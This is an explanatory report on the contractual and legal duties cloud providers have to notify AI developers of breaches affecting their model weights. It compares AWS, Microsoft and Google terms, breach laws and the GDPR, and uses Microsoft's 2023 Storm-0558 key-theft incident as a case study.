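# Breach notice and audit rights for AI model weights held by cloud providers

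## Model weights on rented computers: who holds them and who can see an intrusion

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in a set of files. Training adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model gives good answers. After that, anyone who has the weights and a fairly small amount of ordinary software can run the model.

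Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google has its own cloud business, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights largely on computers that belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing and storage. When someone breaks into a provider, the rules on who must tell the developer, and what the developer may then inspect, come from a patchwork of private contracts, privacy laws, financial regulation and government security programmes. These were mostly written with other information in mind, such as bank records and patients' names.

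Weights are easy to carry off for something so expensive to make. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive and takes about thirteen minutes to send over a ten-gigabit network connection. (Frontier developers seldom publish the sizes of their models.) A competitor that gets the file can run the model or train it further at negligible marginal cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips. The thief also escapes the developer's rules. Many of the limits on what a model will do for its users are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists among the dangers that a thief could remove those limits and distribute an unrestricted version.

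Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, and the model goes on serving its users, so a developer who suspects a theft learns nothing by examining the weights. The evidence, if there is any, is in telemetry, the records that systems keep of their own activity, such as who opened which file and how much data left over the network. Investigators search those records for exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. How reassuring that is depends on who could have noticed a theft and whether they would have had to report it.

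### Where frontier developers keep their weights

From 2019 to 2023 OpenAI ran everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because its agreement with Microsoft required it. It has since struck major deals with AWS (Amazon's cloud), Oracle, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as well, by the count in Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. The newest host is a smaller one. TensorWave, a firm that rents out AI chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, as Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported in November. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw.)

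The big cloud providers also sell their customers access to OpenAI's models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI brings frontier AI to existing AWS environments* describes how Amazon does this through Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Google Cloud and said it would pair the models with Google's infrastructure, which suggests that Google's machines would hold copies of the weights. Microsoft's exclusive license had ended earlier in the year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

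Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found three main cloud suppliers in it, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Anthropic has written its own software to spread work across these clouds and several makes of chip. A model that runs in several clouds needs its weights in each of them. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centers under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on its rivals. Even there, partner companies will obtain the buildings and power and manage the sites, so outsiders will still be near the machines.

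Most of the large hosts compete with Anthropic, their tenant. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into how its business runs. SpaceX owns xAI, another AI developer, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic's warning is about commercial information and does not accuse anyone of looking at weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and use its models, so they would also lose if the weights leaked. Still, a host that discovers a break-in has to decide how much to tell a tenant that is also a competitor, and it may be reluctant to disclose much.

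The number of copies also matters, because a thief needs only one. Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters that their owners control fairly tightly. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, spreads the finished model across rented chips, shared data centers and many regions. *CloakLM* adds that the same file stays in use, unchanged, through millions of requests. A thief will presumably target the copy with the least careful host.

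### Who keeps which records

A cloud provider and its customer divide the work of security, an arrangement providers call shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, the physical machines, the network that joins them and the software that lets many customers share one machine. It also runs the control plane, the systems that manage identities, machines and storage for all customers. The customer decides which of its employees may open which files, chooses what software to run and guards its passwords. The exact split depends on the service. A developer who rents whole machines handles most of the software itself, while one who uses a ready-made storage service leaves nearly all of it to the provider.

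The records are divided in the same way. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in S3, Amazon's storage service. When an engineer requests the file, Amazon's systems check the engineer's identity and permissions before sending it. The developer can keep its own log of the request through CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's account. *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs*, an AWS guide to securing AI applications, recommends using CloudTrail to log every creation, reading, change and deletion in S3. Customers can also use VPC Flow Logs to monitor traffic in and out of their private networks, including traffic to and from jobs that AWS runs for them there. Some records exist only if the customer turns them on. For example, Bedrock can log every request that a customer's staff send to a model, but AWS leaves this logging off by default.

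These records all concern the customer's own account. The provider also keeps records on its staff, control plane and hardware, which customers normally cannot see.

| What happens | In the customer's records? | In the provider's records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee of the developer downloads the weights | Yes, if the developer turned on the right log | Yes |
| A program in the developer's account sends a terabyte to an unknown address | Yes, if the developer logs its network traffic | Probably, as a volume of traffic |
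| A provider's technician logs in to the physical machine underneath | Usually not, though some providers share part of this log | Yes |
| An intruder tampers with the provider's identity system | Often not | Yes, if the provider logs that system well |
| Someone pulls a disk out of a rack | No | Yes, in door records, camera footage and inventories |

A developer that sells its model through a cloud's own service, such as Amazon Bedrock, has even less access to evidence of an intrusion. Amazon explains on its support page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs each developer's models in a dedicated account inside AWS, and that developers cannot access these accounts. A reply to the question *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* on AWS's user forum quotes older AWS documentation, which states that developers upload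 their models to an escrow account and have no access to Bedrock's logs.

This rule protects the businesses that type confidential material into the models, but it also prevents a developer from seeing into the place where a copy of its weights is stored. The businesses' own logs would not help, because they record prompts and answers and would not show somebody reading the weights behind the service. The AWS guide nonetheless assigns control of the model to its developer. The developer did control how the model was trained and what went into it, but it has much less control over who can reach the file. These are the standard terms that AWS publishes, and large developers may have negotiated better ones in private.

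### A break-in at the customer, a break-in at the provider

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer types her password into a fake login page, and the attacker signs in as her and downloads the weights. The cloud provider's systems handled a valid login as they should, so the provider may not know that anything is wrong. If the developer kept the log, it would show a download under her name at three in the morning from an address she has never used. Under the usual split of responsibility, the developer has to discover and explain the loss.

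Now suppose the attacker instead steals the login of a technician at the provider, whose job includes copying customers' disks from one machine to another when hardware fails. The attacker copies the disk that holds the weights and sends the contents out over the provider's network. This is a provider-side compromise, an intrusion into the provider's own systems rather than one customer's account. The developer's log for that night looks normal, and only the provider has a record of the login, the copying and the outgoing traffic. The same login may also have opened hundreds of other customers' disks. In a real provider-side compromise in 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read customers' email.

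Customers can find it hard at first to tell a stolen employee password from a breach of the provider's systems. An intruder who has got into the provider's identity system can produce logins that look like an ordinary employee's in the customer's log. Someone then has to work out which happened, and the provider has the better evidence.

After an intrusion at its cloud provider, a developer needs to know whether the intruder reached its model weights. Finding out takes three steps, and any of them can fail. First, somebody has to tell the developer about the intrusion, which may depend on a notice duty, an obligation in a law or contract to report such events. Second, the developer has to be able to investigate. An audit right would let the developer or a regulator inspect the provider's premises, systems or records, but providers more often offer an assurance report instead, in which an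 independent auditor describes and tests the provider's controls. Third, the evidence has to be good enough to show whether the intruder reached the weights. This depends largely on log retention, the length of time a provider keeps its records before deleting them. Even a provider that reports an intrusion promptly and honestly, and gives the developer's investigators full access, may have already deleted the records they need.

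### The four parts of a notice duty

Every notice duty has a trigger (the event that sets it off), a deadline, a recipient and some required content. Drafters sometimes leave one of these vague, for example by writing "promptly" instead of a deadline that can be measured. This clause, from an invented contract between a provider, Harrow, and a developer, Linden, contains all four parts: "Harrow will notify Linden's security contact within 72 hours of confirming unauthorised access to Linden's data, and will describe the data affected."

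On March 1 an intruder takes over a Harrow technician's account. Harrow's staff notice at noon on March 5 and lock the account. After a two-week investigation, they establish at noon on March 19 that the intruder copied one of Linden's disks. Harrow now has until noon on March 22 to notify Linden, so it can keep its promise and still tell Linden about the theft three weeks after the intruder got in.

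Most of that delay comes from the trigger. The clock starts only when Harrow confirms access to Linden's data, which takes time. If the clause had required notice of any intrusion into a system that can reach Linden's data, the clock would have started on March 5 and run out on March 8, two weeks sooner. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 without changing the trigger would have gained Linden only two days. Harrow may also never owe notice. If it deletes the relevant logs after ten days, before its investigators get to them, they may never confirm that the intruder accessed the disk. The clause therefore gives Harrow an incentive to keep poor records.

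The clause requires Harrow to notify Linden's security contact. If it named the "account administrator" instead, the message might go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Many laws require notice to someone other than the customer, such as a government agency or the company's investors. Harrow could fully meet such a duty while Linden learned of the theft from a newspaper or never learned of it.

The clause requires the notice only to describe the data affected. Harrow could write that an unauthorised party accessed one storage volume and leave Linden to work out that the volume held the weights. Linden would also want to know which files the intruder read and when, how much data left Harrow's network and to what address, and whether Harrow still has logs that would let someone else check these details.

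## Cloud contracts and personal-data breach laws: the rules in place before 2023

Most cloud customers never negotiate a clause like the one between Harrow and Linden. They click to accept the standard terms on the provider's website. The largest AI developers can negotiate better terms, in contracts that stay private. The public terms still matter because small developers get nothing else and large developers' lawyers presumably start from the same text.

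These terms are split between a main agreement, which covers payment, suspension and liability, and a data-processing addendum, which covers privacy. The addendum exists largely because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company that decides how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf, such as a cloud provider, is a processor. The two must have a written contract, and Article 28 lists what it must include, including help with breaches and access for audits, so providers put their promises about intrusions in the addendum.

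### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise

In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) promises to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure "Your Content". That term covers software, data and any results the customer computes on Amazon's machines, so it includes model weights. But no clause of the agreement requires AWS to tell a customer about an intrusion. AWS makes that promise in the addendum, but only for "Customer Data", which there means personal data that the customer has uploaded. AWS (2025) uses this definition in the addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers inside the EU. AWS's *UK G-Cloud 14 Framework Agreement* (2024) includes a copy of its ordinary addendum, which has the same notice and audit clauses. Under its Service Terms, AWS (2026) makes the addendum part of a customer's contract only when the customer processes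 such data.

Microsoft and Google promise breach notice for more kinds of data. Microsoft (2025) defines "Customer Data" in its addendum as all data and software the customer provides through the online service. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* likewise promises notice for all customer data, including personal data.

Cloud providers' contracts already differed before 2023 in the data they covered. AWS's *Data Processing Addendum* (2019) restricted "Customer Data" to personal data. Google Cloud's *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)* (2020) covered any data the customer provided. Microsoft (2022), in the edition in force that September, listed customer data and personal data as separate categories.

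The table lists the main terms. Its liability caps for Microsoft and Google come from contract wording collected by two clause databases, Law Insider and ConductAtlas. The guidance mentioned in the table is Microsoft's *GDPR Breach Notification*.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A breach of AWS's security that leads to loss or alteration of, or access to, personal data the customer uploaded | A breach of security with the same effects on any data or software the customer provided | A breach of Google's security with the same effects on any customer data on systems Google controls |
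| Deadline | "Without undue delay" after AWS becomes aware | "Promptly and without undue delay"; guidance for Azure adds 72 hours from declaring a breach | "Promptly and without undue delay" after Google becomes aware |
| Promised content | What AWS "is able to disclose", allowing for confidentiality | "Detailed information", after an investigation | The nature of the incident, the customer's affected resources, Google's response, its advice and a contact |
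| Excluded events | Attempts that reach neither customer data nor the equipment storing it, such as failed logins and port scans | None in the contract; the guidance leaves out personal data that is confirmed to be unreadable | None listed |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees for the service concerned, and nothing for the value of the content | For subscriptions, twelve months' payments for the product | Twelve months' fees |
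| Audit by the customer | The customer may instruct AWS to carry out its usual outside audit, and may leave if AWS refuses more | An outside firm, at the customer's expense, if reports do not satisfy privacy law | The customer or its auditor, if privacy law requires it; Google may charge a fee |

None of the three providers commits by contract to notifying customers within a set number of hours. Microsoft comes closest with the 72-hour figure in its guidance, but the clock starts only when Microsoft *declares* a breach, much as in Harrow's clause. Microsoft also reserves the right to wait if it believes that telling one customer would raise the risk to others. Descriptions of the contract sometimes include the 72-hour figure anyway. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) lists it among the addendum's terms, but Microsoft's own summary of that May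 2026 update mentions only subcontractors. A few weeks earlier, The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief* (2026) had quoted the clause as saying "promptly and without undue delay", with no figure.

Amazon's addendum says AWS owes no notice of "unsuccessful" incidents, meaning those in which nobody gets unauthorized access to customer data or to equipment that stores it. If an intruder takes control of a storage server but leaves no sign of having read anything, the exclusion does not apply, because the intruder reached the equipment. The duty to notify does not clearly apply either, because it requires access to the data itself. AWS could argue that it owed no notice, and the customer could argue that it did.

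A notice may also fail to reach the right person, because AWS and Microsoft can each choose how to deliver it and make the customer solely responsible for keeping its contact details current. All three providers specify that a notice is not an admission of fault.

A customer who learns of a theft too late, or never, would recover little money under these terms. AWS excludes liability for "the value of your content", which in a theft of weights is nearly the whole loss. The cap on the rest depends on which service failed. A developer that keeps only a single one-terabyte file in Amazon's S3 storage pays about $23 a month at the standard US list price, so the cap would be less than $300 if S3 failed. A large developer's storage bill is much bigger, but the exclusion would still apply. For customers in the EU, AWS lifts both limits where it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. An Azure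 customer also cannot easily appeal to an unwritten duty of care, because Microsoft's subscription agreement disclaims any obligation over customer data beyond those in the agreement or the law.

### An auditor's report in place of an inspection

Article 28 of the GDPR obliges a processor to allow audits, "including inspections", by the controller or an auditor the controller picks. The big providers answer most such requests with documents, mainly the SOC 2 report, which follows a standard of the American accounting profession. The provider describes its system and controls, such as requiring a manager to approve every technician's access to production machines, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. In the Type 2 version, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, and lists any exceptions. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality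 agreement to read the report. Providers supplement it with certificates such as ISO 27001, which covers a company's overall security management.

AWS's *CSA Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire*, a set of standard answers to customers' security questions, presents these documents as the way to evaluate AWS. They are useful because an outside auditor sees records that no customer would be shown. A provider can also lose business over a bad exception, so it has a reason to fix problems before the auditor finds them.

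A SOC 2 report nonetheless gives a developer little help in investigating an intrusion. The auditor tests controls on a sample. If technicians' accounts were used to log in 10,000 times during the year, one of those logins was an intruder's, and the auditor examined 25 of them, the chance that the sample included the intruder's login is one in 400. Even then, the auditor would check whether somebody had approved the access, and would have no reason to find out which customer's disk was opened. The report contains no logs. The provider chooses the auditor and which services the audit covers, and the report comes out months after the events. The standard does require a provider to describe incidents that caused a significant failure to meet its commitments, but a customer reading that description will seldom learn whether its own files were involved.

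All three providers give customers a way to request their own inspection, but in each case it depends on privacy law. Microsoft accepts an additional audit to the extent that the customer's audit requirements under data protection law "cannot reasonably be satisfied" by its reports. The two sides must first agree on scope, timing and fees, and the customer pays for Microsoft's time as well as the auditor's. Google allows customer audits "if required under Applicable Privacy Law", and may reject an auditor that competes with it, in which case the customer must find another or do the audit itself. AWS treats a request for an audit as an instruction to carry out the audit it already commissions every year. A customer may ask for something else, and if AWS declines, the customer's remedy is to end the contract. A developer concerned only with its weights has no privacy-law requirement to invoke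 with any of the three.

The providers have serious reasons for this. One machine or row of racks may serve many customers, so an inspector sent by one customer would be an outsider near the others' data. If 10,000 customers each wanted a two-day visit once a year, a provider would also have to host about 55 inspection teams every day. A single annual audit that every customer can read is much cheaper and probably more thorough than most of those visits would be. Uniform contracts also save effort, and a provider that promised each customer a different deadline might well miss some of them during a crisis.

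Customers can reply that few of them want to inspect a data center in person. After an intrusion, a developer wants the records that concern its own storage, which the provider could extract without exposing other customers' records. The provider's large number of customers is a weaker objection to such requests, since only customers whose data was at risk would make them. Banks, backed by their regulators, have obtained stronger rights than the standard terms offer.

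The providers also ask their own suppliers for broader breach terms than they offer customers. Microsoft (2024) defines a "Data Incident" in its supplier requirements to include breaches of its confidential data as well as personal data. Amazon's *Third Party Security Requirements* apply to security incidents involving any "Amazon Information". AWS could evidently write a clause that covers trade secrets, but it has chosen not to offer one in its standard addendum.

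### Breach laws and the facts they protect

A statute might require a cloud provider to disclose a breach even if its contract does not. In April 2002 an intruder broke into a data center run by the state of California and reached the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees, who did not learn of it for weeks. The legislature passed the first American breach-notification law that year, and it took effect in July 2003. By 2018 all fifty states had such a law.

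State breach laws differ in detail, but most require a business to notify residents of the state if an unauthorized person acquires their personal information. In California, personal information mainly means either a person's name together with data such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or medical information, or an online login with its password. Most of the laws exempt encrypted data unless the intruder also got the key. Many require notice without unreasonable delay but set no deadline in days. Florida and Colorado had 30-day limits before 2023, and California has adopted one that applies from January 2026.

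Cloud providers usually hold personal information for someone else. In California, a company that maintains personal information it does not own must notify the owner "immediately following discovery" of a breach. Florida gives such a company at most ten days. A cloud provider must therefore notify its customer, and the customer must then notify the people affected.

The GDPR works similarly but protects a wider range of data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a work email address counts. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach. This applies however minor the breach, and the controller is supposed to judge how serious it is. Under Article 33(1), the controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's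 rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected too.

European regulators' guidance treats the controller as aware of a breach once the processor has informed it. The 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator therefore does not bind the provider, which must instead tell its customer "without undue delay." If the provider takes three weeks to do so, the regulator's notice is delayed by three weeks through no fault of the customer.

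None of the fifty general state breach-notification statutes covers a company's trade secrets, because each defines protected information by reference to individuals. The closest rules are in financial regulation. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the banks and insurers it licenses to safeguard "nonpublic information", which includes business information whose disclosure would seriously harm the firm, and to report certain intrusions within 72 hours. Several states have since passed similar laws for insurers. These rules don't cover AI developers, which are not licensed banks or insurers, and the reports go to a regulator in any case.

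The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows the owner of a trade secret to sue someone who takes it, within three years of when the owner discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Weights that a developer has taken care to keep secret would very probably qualify as trade secrets. But the Act does not require anyone storing a secret to tell its owner that it was stolen.

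### A stolen volume of weights

Suppose Linden, the fictional developer, leaves Harrow and rents from one of the three big providers on standard terms. An intruder gets into the provider's own systems and reads a storage volume that holds Linden's model weights and nothing else. The provider's investigators confirm this at noon on March 19.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
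| AWS's standard terms | Nobody | No deadline |
| Microsoft's standard terms | Microsoft must tell Linden | Promptly and without undue delay |
| Google's standard terms | Google must tell Linden, and identify the affected resources | Promptly and without undue delay |
| State breach statutes | Nobody | No deadline |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Nobody, unless the weights count as personal data; then the provider must tell Linden | Without undue delay |
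| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Nobody, unless the weights count as personal data; then Linden must tell its regulator if people may be at risk | 72 hours after Linden becomes aware |
| Trade-secret law | Nobody | No deadline |

Under AWS's terms, the result depends entirely on the definition of "Customer Data". Weights are "Your Content", which AWS promises reasonable measures to secure, but they are not personal data, so reading them is not a "Security Incident". AWS would probably tell Linden anyway. Its staff are not supposed to look inside customers' volumes, so they could not easily know that this one held no personal data, and the safest policy would be to notify every customer whose storage the intruder reached. A customer that discovered such a theft by itself would also be furious. Still, Linden would be relying on AWS's caution and good sense, and could not point to a clause that AWS had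 broken.

The answer would change if the volume also held a text file with the name and email address of the engineer who ran the training. That file would be personal data, so the intruder's access to it would be a security incident under the addendum. AWS would then have to notify Linden about the engineer's email address, and Linden could work out from the notice that its weights had been taken. If the GDPR applied, it would also require AWS to notify Linden, though Linden could probably decide that the risk to the engineer was too slight to report to a regulator. California's statute would still not apply, because it does not cover a name and email address without a password or another listed item.

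The definition in Microsoft's and Google's terms favors Linden, though it leaves room for one objection. Microsoft's addendum covers data "provided to Microsoft by, or on behalf of, Customer", and Google's 2020 terms had similar wording. If Linden trained the model on the provider's machines, it never uploaded the weights, so a lawyer could argue that Linden had not "provided" them. Linden would answer that it provided the file when it saved it to the volume, and this seems the better reading. AWS avoids the question in its main agreement by listing computational results as part of "Your Content", but it has no duty of notice attached to that term.

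The deadline is more of a problem. If Microsoft declared a breach as soon as its investigators were sure, notice would be due by noon on March 22 under its guidance. But Microsoft wrote that guidance to explain how it handles personal data under the GDPR, so Linden could not count on it for weights. The test would be "without undue delay", and a court would have to decide afterwards whether Microsoft had taken too long.

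The remaining uncertainty is whether weights can themselves be personal data. Language models sometimes memorize passages of their training text, including names, phone numbers and addresses, and users can occasionally get them to repeat these. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was more cautious that December. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from it is insignificant, which regulators should judge case by case. If Linden's model failed that test, stealing it would be a breach of personal data, and Article 33 would apply along with AWS's addendum. But to use this argument against AWS, Linden would have to claim that its own model leaks personal data, and it probably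 would not want a regulator to read that.

Even if the provider sends a notice, Linden has less right to check what happened than to be told about it. Microsoft must give it "detailed information" and Google must describe the affected resources, but neither promises to hand over logs. Because the volume contains no personal data, the audit clauses don't require the provider to accept an inspection by Linden. Linden could ask for the SOC 2 report, but it might well cover a period that ended before the intruder got in.

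## Storm-0558, 2023: Microsoft's stolen signing key and what customers were told

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials without using their passwords. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let it pose as almost any customer of the company's mail service. Microsoft's standard contract promised notice of unauthorized access to customer data. Email is clearly customer data, so this intrusion did not raise the doubts about definitions that a theft of model weights would. The victims still had great trouble finding out what had happened.

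Most of what outsiders know comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of federal officials and private security experts that the Department of Homeland Security convened to study major incidents. It could make recommendations but not enforce them. For this review it heard from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, several victims and Microsoft's main cloud competitors.

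### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

When someone logs in to a web service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data recording who the user is and when the permission expires. The browser sends the token with each later request so the user doesn't have to retype the password. To prevent forgery, the identity system adds a digital signature, which it computes with a secret number called a signing key. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

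Anyone who gets the signing key can create a valid token for any user. The forger needs no password or code from the user's phone, because those checks take place before the identity system issues a token. Microsoft's mail service also did not check tokens against a list of those Microsoft had issued, so a good forgery looked the same as a real token.

Microsoft ran two identity systems, one for consumers with personal accounts, such as Hotmail users, and one for businesses and governments. Each had its own signing keys, and a consumer key should not have given access to a business mailbox.

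Storm-0558 used a consumer signing key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business customers, but its staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 they stopped replacing them after a manual replacement led to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm to warn engineers that an old key still worked.

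The stolen key worked on business mail because of a separate mistake, which Microsoft described in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both identity systems in one place, to help applications that served both kinds of user. These applications then had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the signing key belonged to the right system. Microsoft explained this in its documentation but did not update the software library that developers used, which still tested only the signature. The engineers who ran the mail service switched to the shared list in 2022 and assumed that the library did both checks. The service then accepted validly signed tokens even when the key belonged to the wrong system.

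To open a mailbox, Storm-0558 forged a token in the name of its owner, such as an official at the Commerce Department, and signed it with the 2016 key. It presented the token to the web version of Outlook, which accepted the signature and opened the mailbox. The group could then download the messages, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Together, the key and the flaw would have opened "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world," the board wrote. (Exchange Online is Microsoft's mail service for organizations.) Storm-0558 used them on 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The personal accounts probably belonged mostly to people connected with the 22 organizations. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to lower the risk of detection, and the board thought it also favored urgent intelligence.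 Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing, and the victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to China. Besides government agencies, the group read mail at three think tanks and four educational institutions.

Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that Storm-0558 had read only email. The key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft logins, including some run by other companies. Microsoft would have had much less evidence about those. Someone using a forged token never logs in, so the identity system has no login to record, and an outside company's application checks the token's signature itself. An AI developer with an internal tool of this kind would have had to search its own logs for visits recorded under employees' names that the employees had not made.

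Some of Microsoft's competitors had designed their identity systems so that one stolen key would give access to much less. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject one it never issued. AWS gives each customer's users separate keys and uses them to derive a signature that authorizes only one specific request. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. The board pointed out that the same group, or one closely tied to it, had targeted identity systems at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011, so Microsoft had years of warning.

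### An alert that depended on a paid log

On June 15, 2023, security staff at the State Department noticed odd activity in its mail systems. The next day, Friday, June 16, a rule they had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi," set off several alerts. The staff had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mail, and the rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, to flag anything unusual. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

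State had the MailItemsAccessed log only because it had bought an expensive license that included Microsoft's premium auditing product. Few if any of the other victims had done so. Spotting the intrusion also took skill. State's analysts had three years' experience of hunting for strange access to mailboxes, while the board heard that few organizations studied this enormous log in any detail. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber-defense agency, later re-enacted the intrusion as well as it could without the stolen key. It concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Any victim with the log switched on would therefore have had the evidence, though it might not have noticed.

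Microsoft had not detected the intrusion itself, and for ten days after State's call it investigated the wrong thing. Its staff assumed that the intruder had stolen passwords or taken over somebody's device. On June 26 they found that the tokens carried the signature of a key that should no longer have been signing anything. The next day Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating. (The board dates Microsoft's cancellation of the key to June 24, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order.)

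Once Microsoft knew about the key, finding the victims became much easier. Its own systems no longer signed tokens with the 2016 key, so any token with that signature had to be the group's work. Only Microsoft could search its logs for the signature, so it was the only party able to tell most victims that anything had happened.

### The notices, from Commerce to Congressman Bacon

Microsoft notified a British organization on June 19 and the Commerce Department on June 23, a week after State raised the alarm. Whether a week counts as "undue delay" under Microsoft's contract is arguable. Microsoft misunderstood the attack for most of that time, and if the 72-hour clock in its guidance started only when it declared a breach, Commerce may have been notified before the deadline. The content of the notice was a bigger problem. Microsoft first gave June 21 as the date Storm-0558 took data from Commerce,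 but logs it supplied later showed the group in Commerce's data on June 6.

Commerce asked for the records to make its own assessment and check whether other bureaus in the department were at risk. Microsoft switched on the premium logging, but this captured only later activity. Microsoft could not supply MailItemsAccessed entries for the weeks of the intrusion because it had never collected them for a customer without the license. Microsoft told Commerce that it had drawn some of its findings from other, internal logs. It shared portions of Commerce's audit logs and a set of internet addresses to search for. The board concluded that Microsoft could not, "or in some cases did not," give victims a full view of the data, and that the gaps kept Commerce from completing its assessment.

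The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defense agency, also could not properly verify what Microsoft told it about the group's earlier activity, because none of the British victims had the premium logs. Microsoft's first advice had led the agency to suspect that the intruder was stealing tokens from victims' phones and computers, particularly iPhones, so its investigators spent two days collecting as many devices as they could. The theory turned out to be wrong. Microsoft at first reported three affected British accounts and later found more victims.

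The board found that Microsoft delayed contacting the US agency CISA because it did not yet know the root cause. CISA eventually approached Microsoft, which had already noticed CISA's re-enactment running in a test account. Detailed briefings followed. A provider has some reason to wait, since early theories are often wrong, and the British lost two days to the one about phones. But Microsoft could have told CISA what it did and did not know.

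Microsoft began notifying individuals around July 4 through text messages, emails to backup addresses and pop-ups in its authenticator app. Criminals imitate all three to steal passwords, and some people took the notices for spam and ignored them. The FBI obtained a list of affected accounts from Microsoft on July 10. It found that some victims did not know anyone had read their mail, and decided to contact every identified owner itself.

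Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later the FBI told him that somebody had broken into his personal email because of a compromise affecting Microsoft, and that he had done nothing wrong. A new password would not have stopped the forged tokens, though the advice had some value because the group had turned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins) after losing the key. The advice also suggested to Bacon that his own password was the weak point. Microsoft later sent a fuller explanation.

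The law also initially prevented Microsoft from telling agencies which of their employees' personal accounts Storm-0558 had read, and Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant. An AI developer would face the same obstacle if an intruder read its engineers' personal email in search of a way in to the weights. The provider would notify the engineers, and the developer would depend on them to tell it.

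When Microsoft publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 11, it named the Commerce Department as a victim without having warned the department.

### Who should pay for security logs

The discovery that only a premium customer could have caught the intrusion embarrassed Microsoft within days. On July 19, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log previously reserved for premium subscribers. It would also double their default log storage period from 90 days to 180.

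Jen Easterly, who then ran CISA, said CISA and Microsoft had been working on the change for more than a year, so the idea predates the hack. CISA added that over several years its staff had identified several logs that were critical to detecting intruders but cost extra on Microsoft's basic business license. Microsoft probably went ahead because of the intrusion. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm of independent analysts, noted that Microsoft still charged for some logging, which some customers considered too basic to security to be an extra.

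Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, was much harsher. In a letter of July 27, Wyden (2023) asked CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to hold Microsoft responsible for negligent security. He recalled the earlier SolarWinds hacking campaign against federal agencies, named after the software company whose product the hackers had tampered with. Afterward, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, Microsoft blamed its customers for using the default logging settings that Microsoft had chosen.

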